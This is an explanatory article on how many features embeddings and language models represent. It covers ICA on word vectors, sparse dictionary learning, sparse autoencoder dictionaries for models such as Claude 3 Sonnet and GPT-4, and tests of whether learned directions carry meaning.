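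Their theorem shows that, for two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A process that makes images from z can then be rewritten as one that starts from f(z), undoes f, and makes the same images. A method given only the images cannot determine whether z or f(z) is the real set of factors, and whatever it learns must be entangled with at least one of the two sets.

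One such function takes two factors, size and brightness, that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. It converts each value to the corresponding point on a bell curve, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. An object with size 0.5 and brightness 0.84 gets the new coordinates 0.24 and 0.76. Reducing only its brightness to 0.5 changes both coordinates to 0.5. Yet the new coordinates, like size and brightness, are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not remove the ambiguity.

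ICA avoids this problem because it allows only linear mixtures. The function in the example is nonlinear, so a process that has to undo it is also nonlinear, and ICA's model excludes it. After whitening, the remaining linear functions can only be rotations and reflections, and any that mix independent non-Gaussian features make them dependent. Whitened Gaussian features stay independent under rotation, so ICA has to exclude them too.

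ICA assumes that embeddings are sums of features, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, so it can't prove the hypothesis. It returns d axes for any set of points that spans the d-dimensional space, whether or not the points are sums of features.

The theorem doesn't rule out success on real images, which may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility by training more than 12,000 networks on seven image collections with known factors, using six methods, six settings of each and 50 random starting points. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to pick out the good networks without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that assumptions are necessary about both the model, so that it settles on a particular solution, and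 the data, so that this solution is the true one.

### What ICA finds in embeddings

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on 17 million words of English and applied ICA to them. They named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. "Dishes", "meat" and "noodles" have high values on one axis, and "cars", "car" and "ferrari" on another. A word can have high values on several axes: "ferrari" also has one on an axis for Italian things, and "kurosawa" has them on the axes for film and Japanese things. ICA's axes did better than PCA's on a word intruder test, which measures how clearly an unrelated word stands out from an axis's top words.

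To find out how many axes it takes to represent a word, they kept the k largest coordinates of each vector and set the rest to zero. They repeated the analogy test with these vectors, counting an answer as right if the expected word was among the ten nearest.

| Coordinates kept (k) | Accuracy with PCA axes | Accuracy with ICA axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
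| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

PCA and ICA must have equal accuracy in the last row, where all 300 coordinates are used, because the two sets of whitened vectors differ only by a rotation. With ten coordinates, ICA keeps about two thirds of the full accuracy and PCA about a quarter, which is good evidence that the ICA axes suit the data better. But about a third of ICA's accuracy depends on the other 290 coordinates, so a word is only roughly a combination of a few axes.

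Yamagiwa and colleagues compared seven languages: English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They used embeddings of 50,000 words per language from fastText, another word-embedding method. They ran ICA on each language separately, then used bilingual dictionaries to pair each English axis with the foreign axis whose values on translated words correlated with it most strongly. The best-matched axes concerned first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. Correlations between paired axes were clearly higher with ICA than with PCA.

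Translation gives a stricter test. If two languages share their axes, an English word's values on the paired axes should identify its translation. The next table gives the percentage of English words whose nearest foreign word was the correct translation, averaged over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. Two of the methods use known translations to fit a map between the languages. "Scrambled" means that the researchers first applied a different random linear transformation to each language's embeddings.

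| Method | Separate embeddings | Separate, scrambled | Pre-aligned embeddings | Pre-aligned, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Fitted rotation | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Scrambling an embedding with an invertible linear transformation hardly affects ICA, because whitening cancels the transformation. This answers Elhage and colleagues' concern that one could apply such a transformation without changing the model's outputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute ICA's higher score on the second set of embeddings to the fact that those embeddings were already aligned. But if the alignment was linear, it can't explain the higher score, because ICA would have cancelled it too.

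They call the axes "nearly universal". A score of 19.5% is far above chance with 50,000 words to choose from, which means that many axes must correspond. But a fitted linear map gets 84.7% from the same vectors, so the two languages share much more structure than the paired ICA axes capture. ICA's score is also not wholly unsupervised, because the pairing of axes uses a dictionary.

Similar axes also appeared in other kinds of model. In BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, "shore" had high values on the axis for ships and the sea in two sentences about coasts, and a value near zero in a sentence with the phrase "shore up". Yamagiwa and colleagues also passed 100,000 photographs through five image models with 368 to 768 dimensions. Photographs of alcoholic drinks had high values on one shared axis, and "beer", "bottle" and "wine" had high values on the fastText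 axis paired with it.

The pairing procedure found 276 ICA axes that had a partner in all five image models. It found 292 such axes for PCA, although these matched less well. The procedure starts with the strongest correlation and works downwards, so many axes get a partner even if the resemblance is weak, and the 276 is therefore not a count of shared features.

### How many axes come back

FastICA starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step. Hyvärinen points out that it is not guaranteed to reach the best solution and that it will return components even from pure noise. He recommends repeating the analysis with different starting points or on different data. His proposed null baseline for comparing two datasets is how similar their components would be if the rotation after whitening were completely random.

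Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times on fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They grouped the resulting axes into 300 clusters per language and scored each cluster by the average correlation between its axes minus their average correlation with axes outside it. A perfectly reproducible axis would score close to 1. The score exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. By this standard, most of the 300 axes from a single run are therefore not reproducible, even when the model and data stay the same.

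Japanese had fewer stable axes than Chinese, although Yamagiwa and colleagues had measured a higher median kurtosis for the Japanese axes (21) than for the Chinese ones (12). This is evidence against one possible explanation for the unstable axes, that part of each space is nearly Gaussian and gives ICA little basis for choosing directions there. Under that explanation, Japanese should have had the larger number of stable axes. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used somewhat different vocabularies.

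Li and colleagues then compared the languages using the best 118 axes from each, including many Japanese axes that had missed the 0.8 threshold. Of the 354 axes, 120 had a significant match in another language. These 120 formed 47 groups, 26 of which covered all three languages. With so many words, even a correlation of about 0.15 was significant. The matches tend to share a theme rather than a precise meaning. For example, one group combines an English axis for "boat", "sail" and "buoy" with Japanese and Chinese axes for fishing and whaling.

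Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes belonged together. They agreed with each other 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Since even people who know the languages often disagree about whether two axes are the same, any count of shared axes is uncertain too.

### The dependence that remains

ICA returns components that are uncorrelated but usually not independent. Two variables are independent only if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. Hyvärinen notes that this imposes infinitely many conditions, while a linear transformation has only a finite number of entries to adjust.

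Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains between the ICA components of 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. For each pair of components, they squared each word's two values, multiplied the squares and averaged the products over all words. Independent components would give 1. The axes for dishes and beer gave 1.93, while the axes for dishes and professions (such as "statesman" and "astronomer") gave 0.99. An axis for DNA and proteins and another for acids gave 2.32, mainly because words like "ribose" score highly on both.

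They also asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two axes was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the axis with the strongest remaining dependence in 69% of cases and a weakly dependent one in 27%. The remaining dependence therefore reflects meaning and is not just noise.

This weakens the guarantee that ICA finds the true directions, since the guarantee assumes independence. Hyvärinen reports that ICA tolerates some violations in practice. Correlation is a more definite problem, because whitening makes all components uncorrelated. If "December" and "Christmas" are features, for example, their activations are correlated, so ICA cannot return both exactly.

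Related axes also make it unclear what to count. In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024) reordered 300 ICA axes so that neighbours have similar meanings. One series of consecutive axes covers laws, courts, lawsuits and criminal charges, and another covers Russia, Poland, Germany and France. Each axis could be a separate feature or part of a broader one, and ICA's criterion of non-Gaussianity doesn't determine which description the model uses.

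### Why neither method can count past d

PCA returns perpendicular directions, and a d-dimensional space can hold at most d of them. ICA's directions need not be perpendicular in the original space, but they are after whitening, so the limit is the same. Yamagiwa's group and Li and colleagues both list this limit among the limitations of their work. Analyzing 300-dimensional word vectors yields 300 axes, and analyzing BERT's vectors yields 768, because the models' designers chose those dimensions. Discarding unstable axes or those with little variance can only lower the number.

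If a model has more features than dimensions, the axes may also be wrong. For example, if the three topics lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane and each appears independently in 10% of headlines, the variance is the same in every direction. The kurtosis is also the same, at about 2.6, because the contributions of the three topics add up to the same total in every direction. A version of ICA that maximises kurtosis therefore cannot distinguish one angle from another. It returns two perpendicular axes, although no two of the topic directions are perpendicular, and its output does not show that there were three topics.

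Hyvärinen mentions that the matrix need not be square. But a matrix with more directions than dimensions has no inverse, so a vector no longer determines its activations. In the three-topic example, adding the same amount of tennis, cooking and banking to any headline leaves its vector unchanged. A method that looks for more than d features therefore needs a further assumption to choose among the possible activations, and the usual one is that only a few features are active at once.

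## Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Because equal amounts of the three topics cancel out, every description of the diet headline has the form

(1 + c) tennis + (1 + c) cooking + c banking

for some number c. Only two values of c leave any topic out. With c = 0, the headline is about tennis and cooking. With c = −1, it is about banking alone, with a strength of −1. If strengths can't be negative, c = 0 gives the only description with fewer than three active topics. A rule that prefers few active features can therefore settle the activations even when there are more directions than dimensions.

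Sparsity also helps to find the directions. Suppose again that each topic appears independently in 10% of headlines, always with strength 1. About 90% of the headlines that have any topic then have exactly one, and their points lie in three directions from the centre, 120 degrees apart. A plot would show these three directions clearly, although the kurtosis is the same at every angle.

When embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and each input activates several features, nobody can read the directions off a plot. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest activations exactly is NP-hard (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). No known method is fast in every case, so in practice people use approximations.

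### Sparse coding

The standard way to state the problem is called sparse coding. It looks for m unit vectors a1 to am, and for activations z1(x) to zm(x) on each input x, that minimise the total squared error

Σ ‖f(x) − z1(x)a1 − z2(x)a2 − ... − zm(x)am‖²

where the sum runs over all inputs and at most k of the activations may differ from zero on any one input. Algorithms usually alternate between the directions and the activations, improving one while holding the other fixed.

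*Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) explains how K-SVD, a common algorithm of this kind, works on word vectors. It starts with m random directions, or atoms. For each word, it picks the atom closest in direction to the word's vector and subtracts the vector's projection onto it. It then picks the atom closest to the remainder, refits the amounts of both atoms together, and continues until it has used k atoms. Next, it updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the words that use it, subtracts the other atoms' contributions from their vectors, and points the atom in the direction that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible. It then picks atoms for each word again and repeats the process.

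With k = 1, each word belongs to a single atom and the method reduces to ordinary clustering. With a larger k, a word can belong to several clusters, so "tie" can be grouped with both shirts and football scores.

The user has to set m and k before the algorithm starts. Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to either, because the lowest achievable error never increases as they grow. In the extreme case, one atom for every word gives zero error with k = 1, as one feature for each headline did earlier.

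### Discourse atoms

Arora and colleagues applied K-SVD to 300-dimensional word vectors from Wikipedia to recover the senses of ambiguous words. They called the resulting vectors discourse atoms because each represents a topic a text might discuss. The words nearest to one atom are "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol", and those nearest to another are "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor".

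Arora and colleagues chose k = 5, so a weighted sum of at most five atoms approximates each word's vector. A word's atoms tend to be quite different from each other, so their squared weights add up to roughly the squared length of the vector. Additional atoms have to share this fixed total, so their weights soon become too small to distinguish from noise. The five atoms for "tie" concern clothes, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is a mistake, which Arora and colleagues say is common for the last one or two atoms. Five atoms are therefore too many for some words. They also don't correspond to five senses, since two of the atoms for "tie" are about sport.

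They chose about 2,000 atoms for reproducibility. When they ran the algorithm several times from different random starts, a large fraction of the atoms from one run very closely matched atoms from another. Merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates therefore gave a dictionary of about the same size. If each run had produced a different sample from a much larger set of atoms, the merged dictionary would have been nearly twice as large.

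This is a better reason than low error, but it shows only that the list is fairly stable at this size. Another size might be stable too, since a coarse division of topics can be as reproducible as a fine one. The figure of 2,000 is therefore best read as the number of topics at one level of detail. Arora and colleagues describe the atoms as too coarse to stand for word senses, because the dictionary database WordNet lists far more than 2,000 senses. They also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless because they were either used for very many words or close to none.

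Zhu, Noraset and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Sense Definition Modeling Using Word Sense Decompositions*, used the same method to generate dictionary definitions for each sense of a word. They also had 300-dimensional vectors and a limit of five atoms per word, but they started from word2vec vectors for 50,000 common words, trained on Google News. They obtained 4,058 distinct atoms, about twice as many. Their decomposition of "cabinet" is

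v(cabinet) = 0.93 A344 + 0.47 A1284 + 1.6 A1520 + 0.47 A2328 + 0.81 A3092 + noise

The nearest words to A344 are "closet", "cupboard" and "drawers", and those to A1284 are "stoneware", "china" and "dinnerware". The other three atoms are about parliaments, appointments and ministries. Zhu and colleagues note that these five atoms represent only two distinct senses, furniture and politics, and they added a step that merges definitions that are too similar. So the 4,058 atoms are all different vectors, but they represent fewer than 4,058 different meanings. Arora and colleagues used different text, a different embedding method and perhaps a different vocabulary, so we can't conclude from the two totals that one space has more directions than the other.

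Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues arrived at a much smaller number. They trained 200-dimensional word vectors on American reports of more than 300,000 violent deaths, kept the limit of five atoms per word, and tried dictionaries with between 15 and 2,000 atoms. They compared the dictionaries on three scores:

- Coherence is the average similarity among the 25 words closest to an atom.
- Diversity is the share of distinct words when one pools these 25-word lists for all atoms.
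- Coverage is the proportion of the variance in the word vectors that the dictionary explains.

Coherence declined slowly as the number of atoms increased. Beyond about 225 atoms, diversity fell quickly and coverage improved little, so 225 was chosen. The error curve alone suggested about 250.

The resulting list is useful to somebody who studies violent deaths, with topics for long guns, sedatives and preparations for death. But the diversity score favours short lists of topics largely regardless of the embedding, because longer lists have to repeat words. Two thousand atoms have 50,000 places in their word lists, and the vocabulary had only about 28,000 terms, so diversity could not have exceeded 0.56 even if every atom had represented a separate topic. The 225 topics are also a readable but incomplete summary of the space, since the chosen dictionary has a coverage of 0.63, which leaves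 more than a third of the variance unexplained.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

K-SVD searches for the right atoms separately for each vector, which is slow when there are billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a fixed calculation learned during training. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it could scale to the 8 billion vectors they wanted to use. They also worried that stronger search methods might recover features that the language model cannot access, since the model cannot solve a hard search problem at every layer.

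Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version that fixes the number of active latents directly. (They write n for the number of latents, which is m here.) It has three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b from the input x and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one number for each of the m latents.
2. A rule called TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.
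3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the direction of its latent, adds up the results and adds b back.

In symbols,

z = TopK(Wenc(x − b)), x̂ = Wdec z + b

where the columns of Wdec are the directions in the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and b to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction.

We can follow the diet headline through a small example with d = 2, m = 3, k = 2 and b = 0. The latents point along the three topic directions. The encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, which is how Gao and colleagues initialize their autoencoders.

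| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK | Contribution to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.25, 0.43) |
| Banking | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (0.25, 0.43). The right latents are active, but the reconstruction is only half as long as the original (0.5, 0.87), and the loss is 0.25. Doubling the encoder's outputs would make this reconstruction exact, but the reconstruction of a headline about tennis alone would then be twice as long as it should be. No encoder of this form gives the right strengths for every headline with one or two topics, whereas a search would find them all. Gao and colleagues measured a similar error in real autoencoders. The reconstruction improved noticeably when they kept the active latents and the decoder fixed but searched for better strengths.

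The choice of k also affects what a dictionary contains. With k = 1, none of the three latents in the example could rebuild the diet headline, but a fourth latent along (0.5, 0.87) would do so exactly. A tight limit on active latents therefore favors latents that represent combinations of features, so the number of useful latents depends on k as well as on the model.

Earlier autoencoders controlled sparsity by setting negative encoder outputs to zero and adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the activations. This penalty makes all activations too small. If a single latent with activation z reconstructs a feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but it uses exactly k latents for every input, however simple or complicated the input is. JumpReLU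 learns a threshold for each latent and sets any output below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing during training. A latent that is never among the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from the loss and tends to stay inactive. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in ten million tokens, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' autoencoders died.

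They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting with matching encoder and decoder directions and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild whatever the active ones have missed. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead latents more directly, by periodically resetting them to respond to inputs that the dictionary rebuilt badly.

Sparse autoencoders can finish training without dead latents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. In the astronomy data, dead latents appeared only with k = 16, the tightest sparsity limit, and all of them had recovered by the end of training.

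The number of latents counted as live depends on the size of the sample as well as on the training method. A latent for something that appears once in a hundred million tokens would probably look dead on a sample of ten million, even if it worked perfectly.

### The large dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons (the units whose outputs form the vector, so d = 512). Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 per neuron, and they analysed one with 4,096 in detail. All these dictionaries describe the same 512-dimensional space, so the range of sizes reflects what the researchers chose to try. They also looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality, but found none that satisfied them.

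Templeton and colleagues moved to a commercial model in 2024. The dictionary with 34 million latents described earlier was the largest of three.

| Latents (m) | Dead | Live (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

To allocate their computing budget, they measured how the training loss depended on the number of latents and training steps. The best number of latents grew roughly as a power of the budget, so a laboratory using this method would choose a larger dictionary for the same model if it had more computing power.

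Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, one of the company's language models. They also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error on a scale where 1 means always guessing the average vector. In the notation used here, with natural logarithms, it is

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log m − 0.042 log k log m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

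Only the first term depends on m. With k = 32, it is proportional to m^−0.16, and the second term is 0.20. The formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Extrapolated to a billion, it gives 0.25.

The first term of this curve is a power law, which has no point where it clearly bends. Such a bend might have shown where the dictionary had found all the model's features, if the model had a definite number of them. Each sixteenfold increase in m removes about 36% of the term, whether one starts from a thousand latents or a million. A power law still appears to bend on ordinary axes, but where it appears to bend depends on the range plotted. The fits in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* are also power laws. For text embeddings with k = 16, doubling the number of latents lowers the error by about 8%.

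The second term is the error that more latents would not remove. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come from noise or from other structure in the activations. Their largest dictionary is far from complete. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* says that a full map of a leading model's concepts may need "billions or trillions of features", a thousandfold range that is closer to a guess than an estimate.

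More recent dictionaries are not necessarily larger. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. They covered three places in each of the model's 28 layers, so the 65,000-latent dictionaries for one target add up to about 5.5 million latents. Such a total depends on how many places the researchers cover, and the same feature can turn up in several of them.

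Larger dictionaries did not always help. On the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, replacing the activations with reconstructions gave less stable results with larger dictionaries than with smaller ones. He and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split stable features into narrower, less consistent ones (feature splitting).

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

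Templeton and colleagues found that whether their dictionaries contained a latent for a concept was related to how often the concept's name occurs in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. They tested 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept.

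The dictionaries nearly always had a latent for common concepts and usually lacked one for rare concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For a dictionary with 12 million live latents, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. They concluded that representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

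A simple model may explain why the threshold behaves like this. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary's N live latents represent the N most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues speculate about this connection to Zipf's law. They also point out that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents.

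This relation can be used to predict what a larger dictionary will add, but not how many concepts there are in total. Over the range Templeton and colleagues tested, dictionaries with more live latents kept reaching rarer concepts. The relation may also reflect the autoencoder's training data more than the language model. The autoencoder and the language model were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so the researchers could not tell whether concept frequencies in the autoencoder's data or the model's data mattered. If the autoencoder's data matters, training it on chemistry papers would produce latents for rare elements without any change in the model.

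### Why the number of latents is not a measurement

The number of live latents depends on the experimenter's choices, even though nobody sets it directly, as they do m. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 32-fold increase in m produced about 11 times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues kept about 93% of their 16 million latents alive for GPT-4, compared with 35% of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, and better remedies for dead latents may explain much of the gap. So we can't conclude from their 15 million live latents that GPT-4 has more features than Claude 3 Sonnet.

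Dictionary size can be informative about a model if everything else is held fixed. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, and found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. This is a real difference between the models, and it fits the idea that larger models represent more features. But the number of latents needed depends on the error chosen.

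The experimenters chose the number of latents in each dictionary. The sizes 512, 4,096, 131,072, 1,048,576 and 33,554,432 are all powers of two, which are convenient for computer hardware, and the experimenters would have obtained dictionaries of the same sizes from any other model.

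## Testing whether a direction means anything

Counting only the latents that correspond to something in the model would be more informative than reporting the size of the dictionary, but it requires a reliable test of meaning. Most researchers start by reading the inputs with the highest values on a direction and looking for a theme. They usually name ICA axes, discourse atoms and latents this way.

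### Lists of top examples

A list of top examples shows only one end of a direction, and only for the inputs in one collection. In the headline space, the direction (0.5, 0.87, 0) is exactly opposite to banking. The tennis and cooking headlines both have the value 0.5 on it, and the banking headline has −1. If the collection contained only tennis and banking headlines, the top examples would all be about tennis, and this would look like a tennis direction. If it contained only cooking and banking headlines, this would look like a cooking direction.

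Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this effect in a real model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences with the highest values on a neuron could suggest one theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another.

People and language models also find themes too easily. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a language model to label latents. One latent fired on the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the model labeled it as relating to individuals or entities with authority over something. The latent came from a network with random weights, which could not have learned a concept of authority.

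### The word intruder test

In the word intruder test, a judge sees five words, four that score highest on a direction and one from elsewhere, and has to pick the odd one out. Only one answer is right, so a judge who sees no connection between the four words and has to guess will be right 20% of the time.

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, ran this test on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors they had trained mostly on news and parliamentary debates. They tested both ends of every axis, for a total of 1,024 questions per set of axes. They drew each intruder from the top 10% of words at a randomly chosen end of another axis. Three people answered the questions for the original coordinates and for the ICA axes.

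They also gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so they asked it each question five times, rotating the words' positions each time, and required at least three correct answers. The table gives the number of ends for which each judge found the intruder.

| Judge | Original coordinates | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 205 | 205 | 205 |
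| People (average) | 317 | not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

The original coordinates serve as a null baseline because their orientation is arbitrary. People still found the intruder on them more often than they would by guessing, probably because nearby words tend to be similar, so the top words on any direction have some chance of being related. The answers also show that people readily see themes. On the original coordinates, all three people agreed on the right intruder for 90 ends, but they agreed on the same wrong word for 120, when guessing would have produced only about 33 such wrong agreements. On the ICA axes, they agreed on the right intruder for 190 ends and on the same wrong word for 82.

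We can turn the scores into a rough count of meaningful ends. Suppose that a judge always finds the intruder when the four words have a theme, and guesses otherwise. If t ends have a theme, the expected score is

t + 0.2 (1,024 − t)

The average human score of 426 then gives t = 276, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give 328 and 399. For the original coordinates, human judges' scores give t = 141, although nothing distinguishes these coordinates from any other set of axes. Musil and Mareček also counted the axes that have a group of words far out on one side only, since they suspect that the others contain mainly noise. Most axes, about 361, were one-sided. These four estimates of the number of meaningful ICA axes for the same word vectors range from 276 to 399.

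Passing the test shows only that the words at the very end of an axis belong together. It doesn't show that a word halfway along has half as much of the property those words share, or that a model would use the axis for anything.

### Predicting activations from a description

Automated scoring can cover weaker activations too. One language model reads texts on which a latent fires strongly and writes a description of what they have in common. A second language model receives only the description and has to predict when the latent fires. Heap and colleagues describe three versions of the prediction task:

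- In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score depends on the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, the model picks out the texts that contain a token on which the latent fires.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are between markers, and the model judges whether they are the ones on which the latent fires.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so the other two are more common in large studies. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a form of detection in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested descriptions of 200 latents from each autoencoder, using 100 texts per description. The latent fired with varying strength on 50 of the texts, and the other 50 were chosen at random from texts where it did not fire. The score is the share of texts that the second model classified correctly, so guessing would give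 about 0.5.

This test is stricter than reading only the top examples, because a description that fits only those examples loses marks. But a description that is too broad loses very little. If a latent fires only on texts about clay-court tennis, "sport" fits all 50 texts on which it fires and correctly predicts that it won't fire on most of the random texts, because few of them are about sport. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the description has the same scope as the latent. A count of features depends on that scope, because "sport" could be one feature or cover dozens of narrower ones.

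### Changing a direction and observing the output

The intruder test and automated scoring are based only on the inputs a direction responds to. To find out whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to change it and observe what the model does. They can set a latent to zero, add a steering vector, or replace a latent's value with its value on another input.

Korznikov and colleagues used a test called RAVEL, which takes the last approach. The model processes the word "Paris" in a factual statement, and the researchers replace some of the latents' values with those from "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its inhabitants speak. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

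An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 on this measure, the average of 0 on one part and 1 on the other. The researchers train a mask to select which of tens of thousands of latents to replace. A good score therefore shows that some combination of latents separates a city's country from its language, but not that any single latent represents either one.

Limiting the number of edits makes the test stricter. Shi and colleagues describe one such test, which Makelov and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model has to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. The test is whether changing a few latents has the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from another prompt.

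### How well random directions do

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much of a dictionary's performance depends on learned directions. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and Llama 3 8B, from Meta. The dictionaries for Gemma had 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions of the latents are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
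- With a frozen encoder, each latent fires according to a random projection of the input, and only the directions learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The next table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma with about 160 active latents, averaged over three runs. The middle column shows how well a single latent predicts concepts such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. For each concept, the researchers used the latent that best separated examples with the concept from those without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

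| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88 on automated scoring, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. Some latents in the restricted dictionaries even had abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits.

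The soft-frozen results are the most surprising. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature direction has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying close enough to one of the 73,728 starting directions for training to reach it. If the model has definite feature directions, a soft-frozen dictionary therefore almost certainly contains none of them exactly, yet it does nearly as well as a fully trained one on most of the tests.

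A soft-frozen latent can still learn a great deal. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to that direction. If this component points towards a feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the required cosine to 0.95, the component at right angles could be at most 0.31 long, and the RAVEL score fell to 0.68 and the accuracy of the best latent to 0.64. These results show that a dictionary can score well with inaccurate directions, but not that it can do so without learning.

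The fully frozen versions are better null baselines, although each still learns something. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Automated scoring and the accuracy column depend only on when latents fire, so it is less surprising that the frozen-decoder version keeps 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing in that column. Its RAVEL score, which depends on the directions, is only 0.05 above that of an edit that changes nothing.

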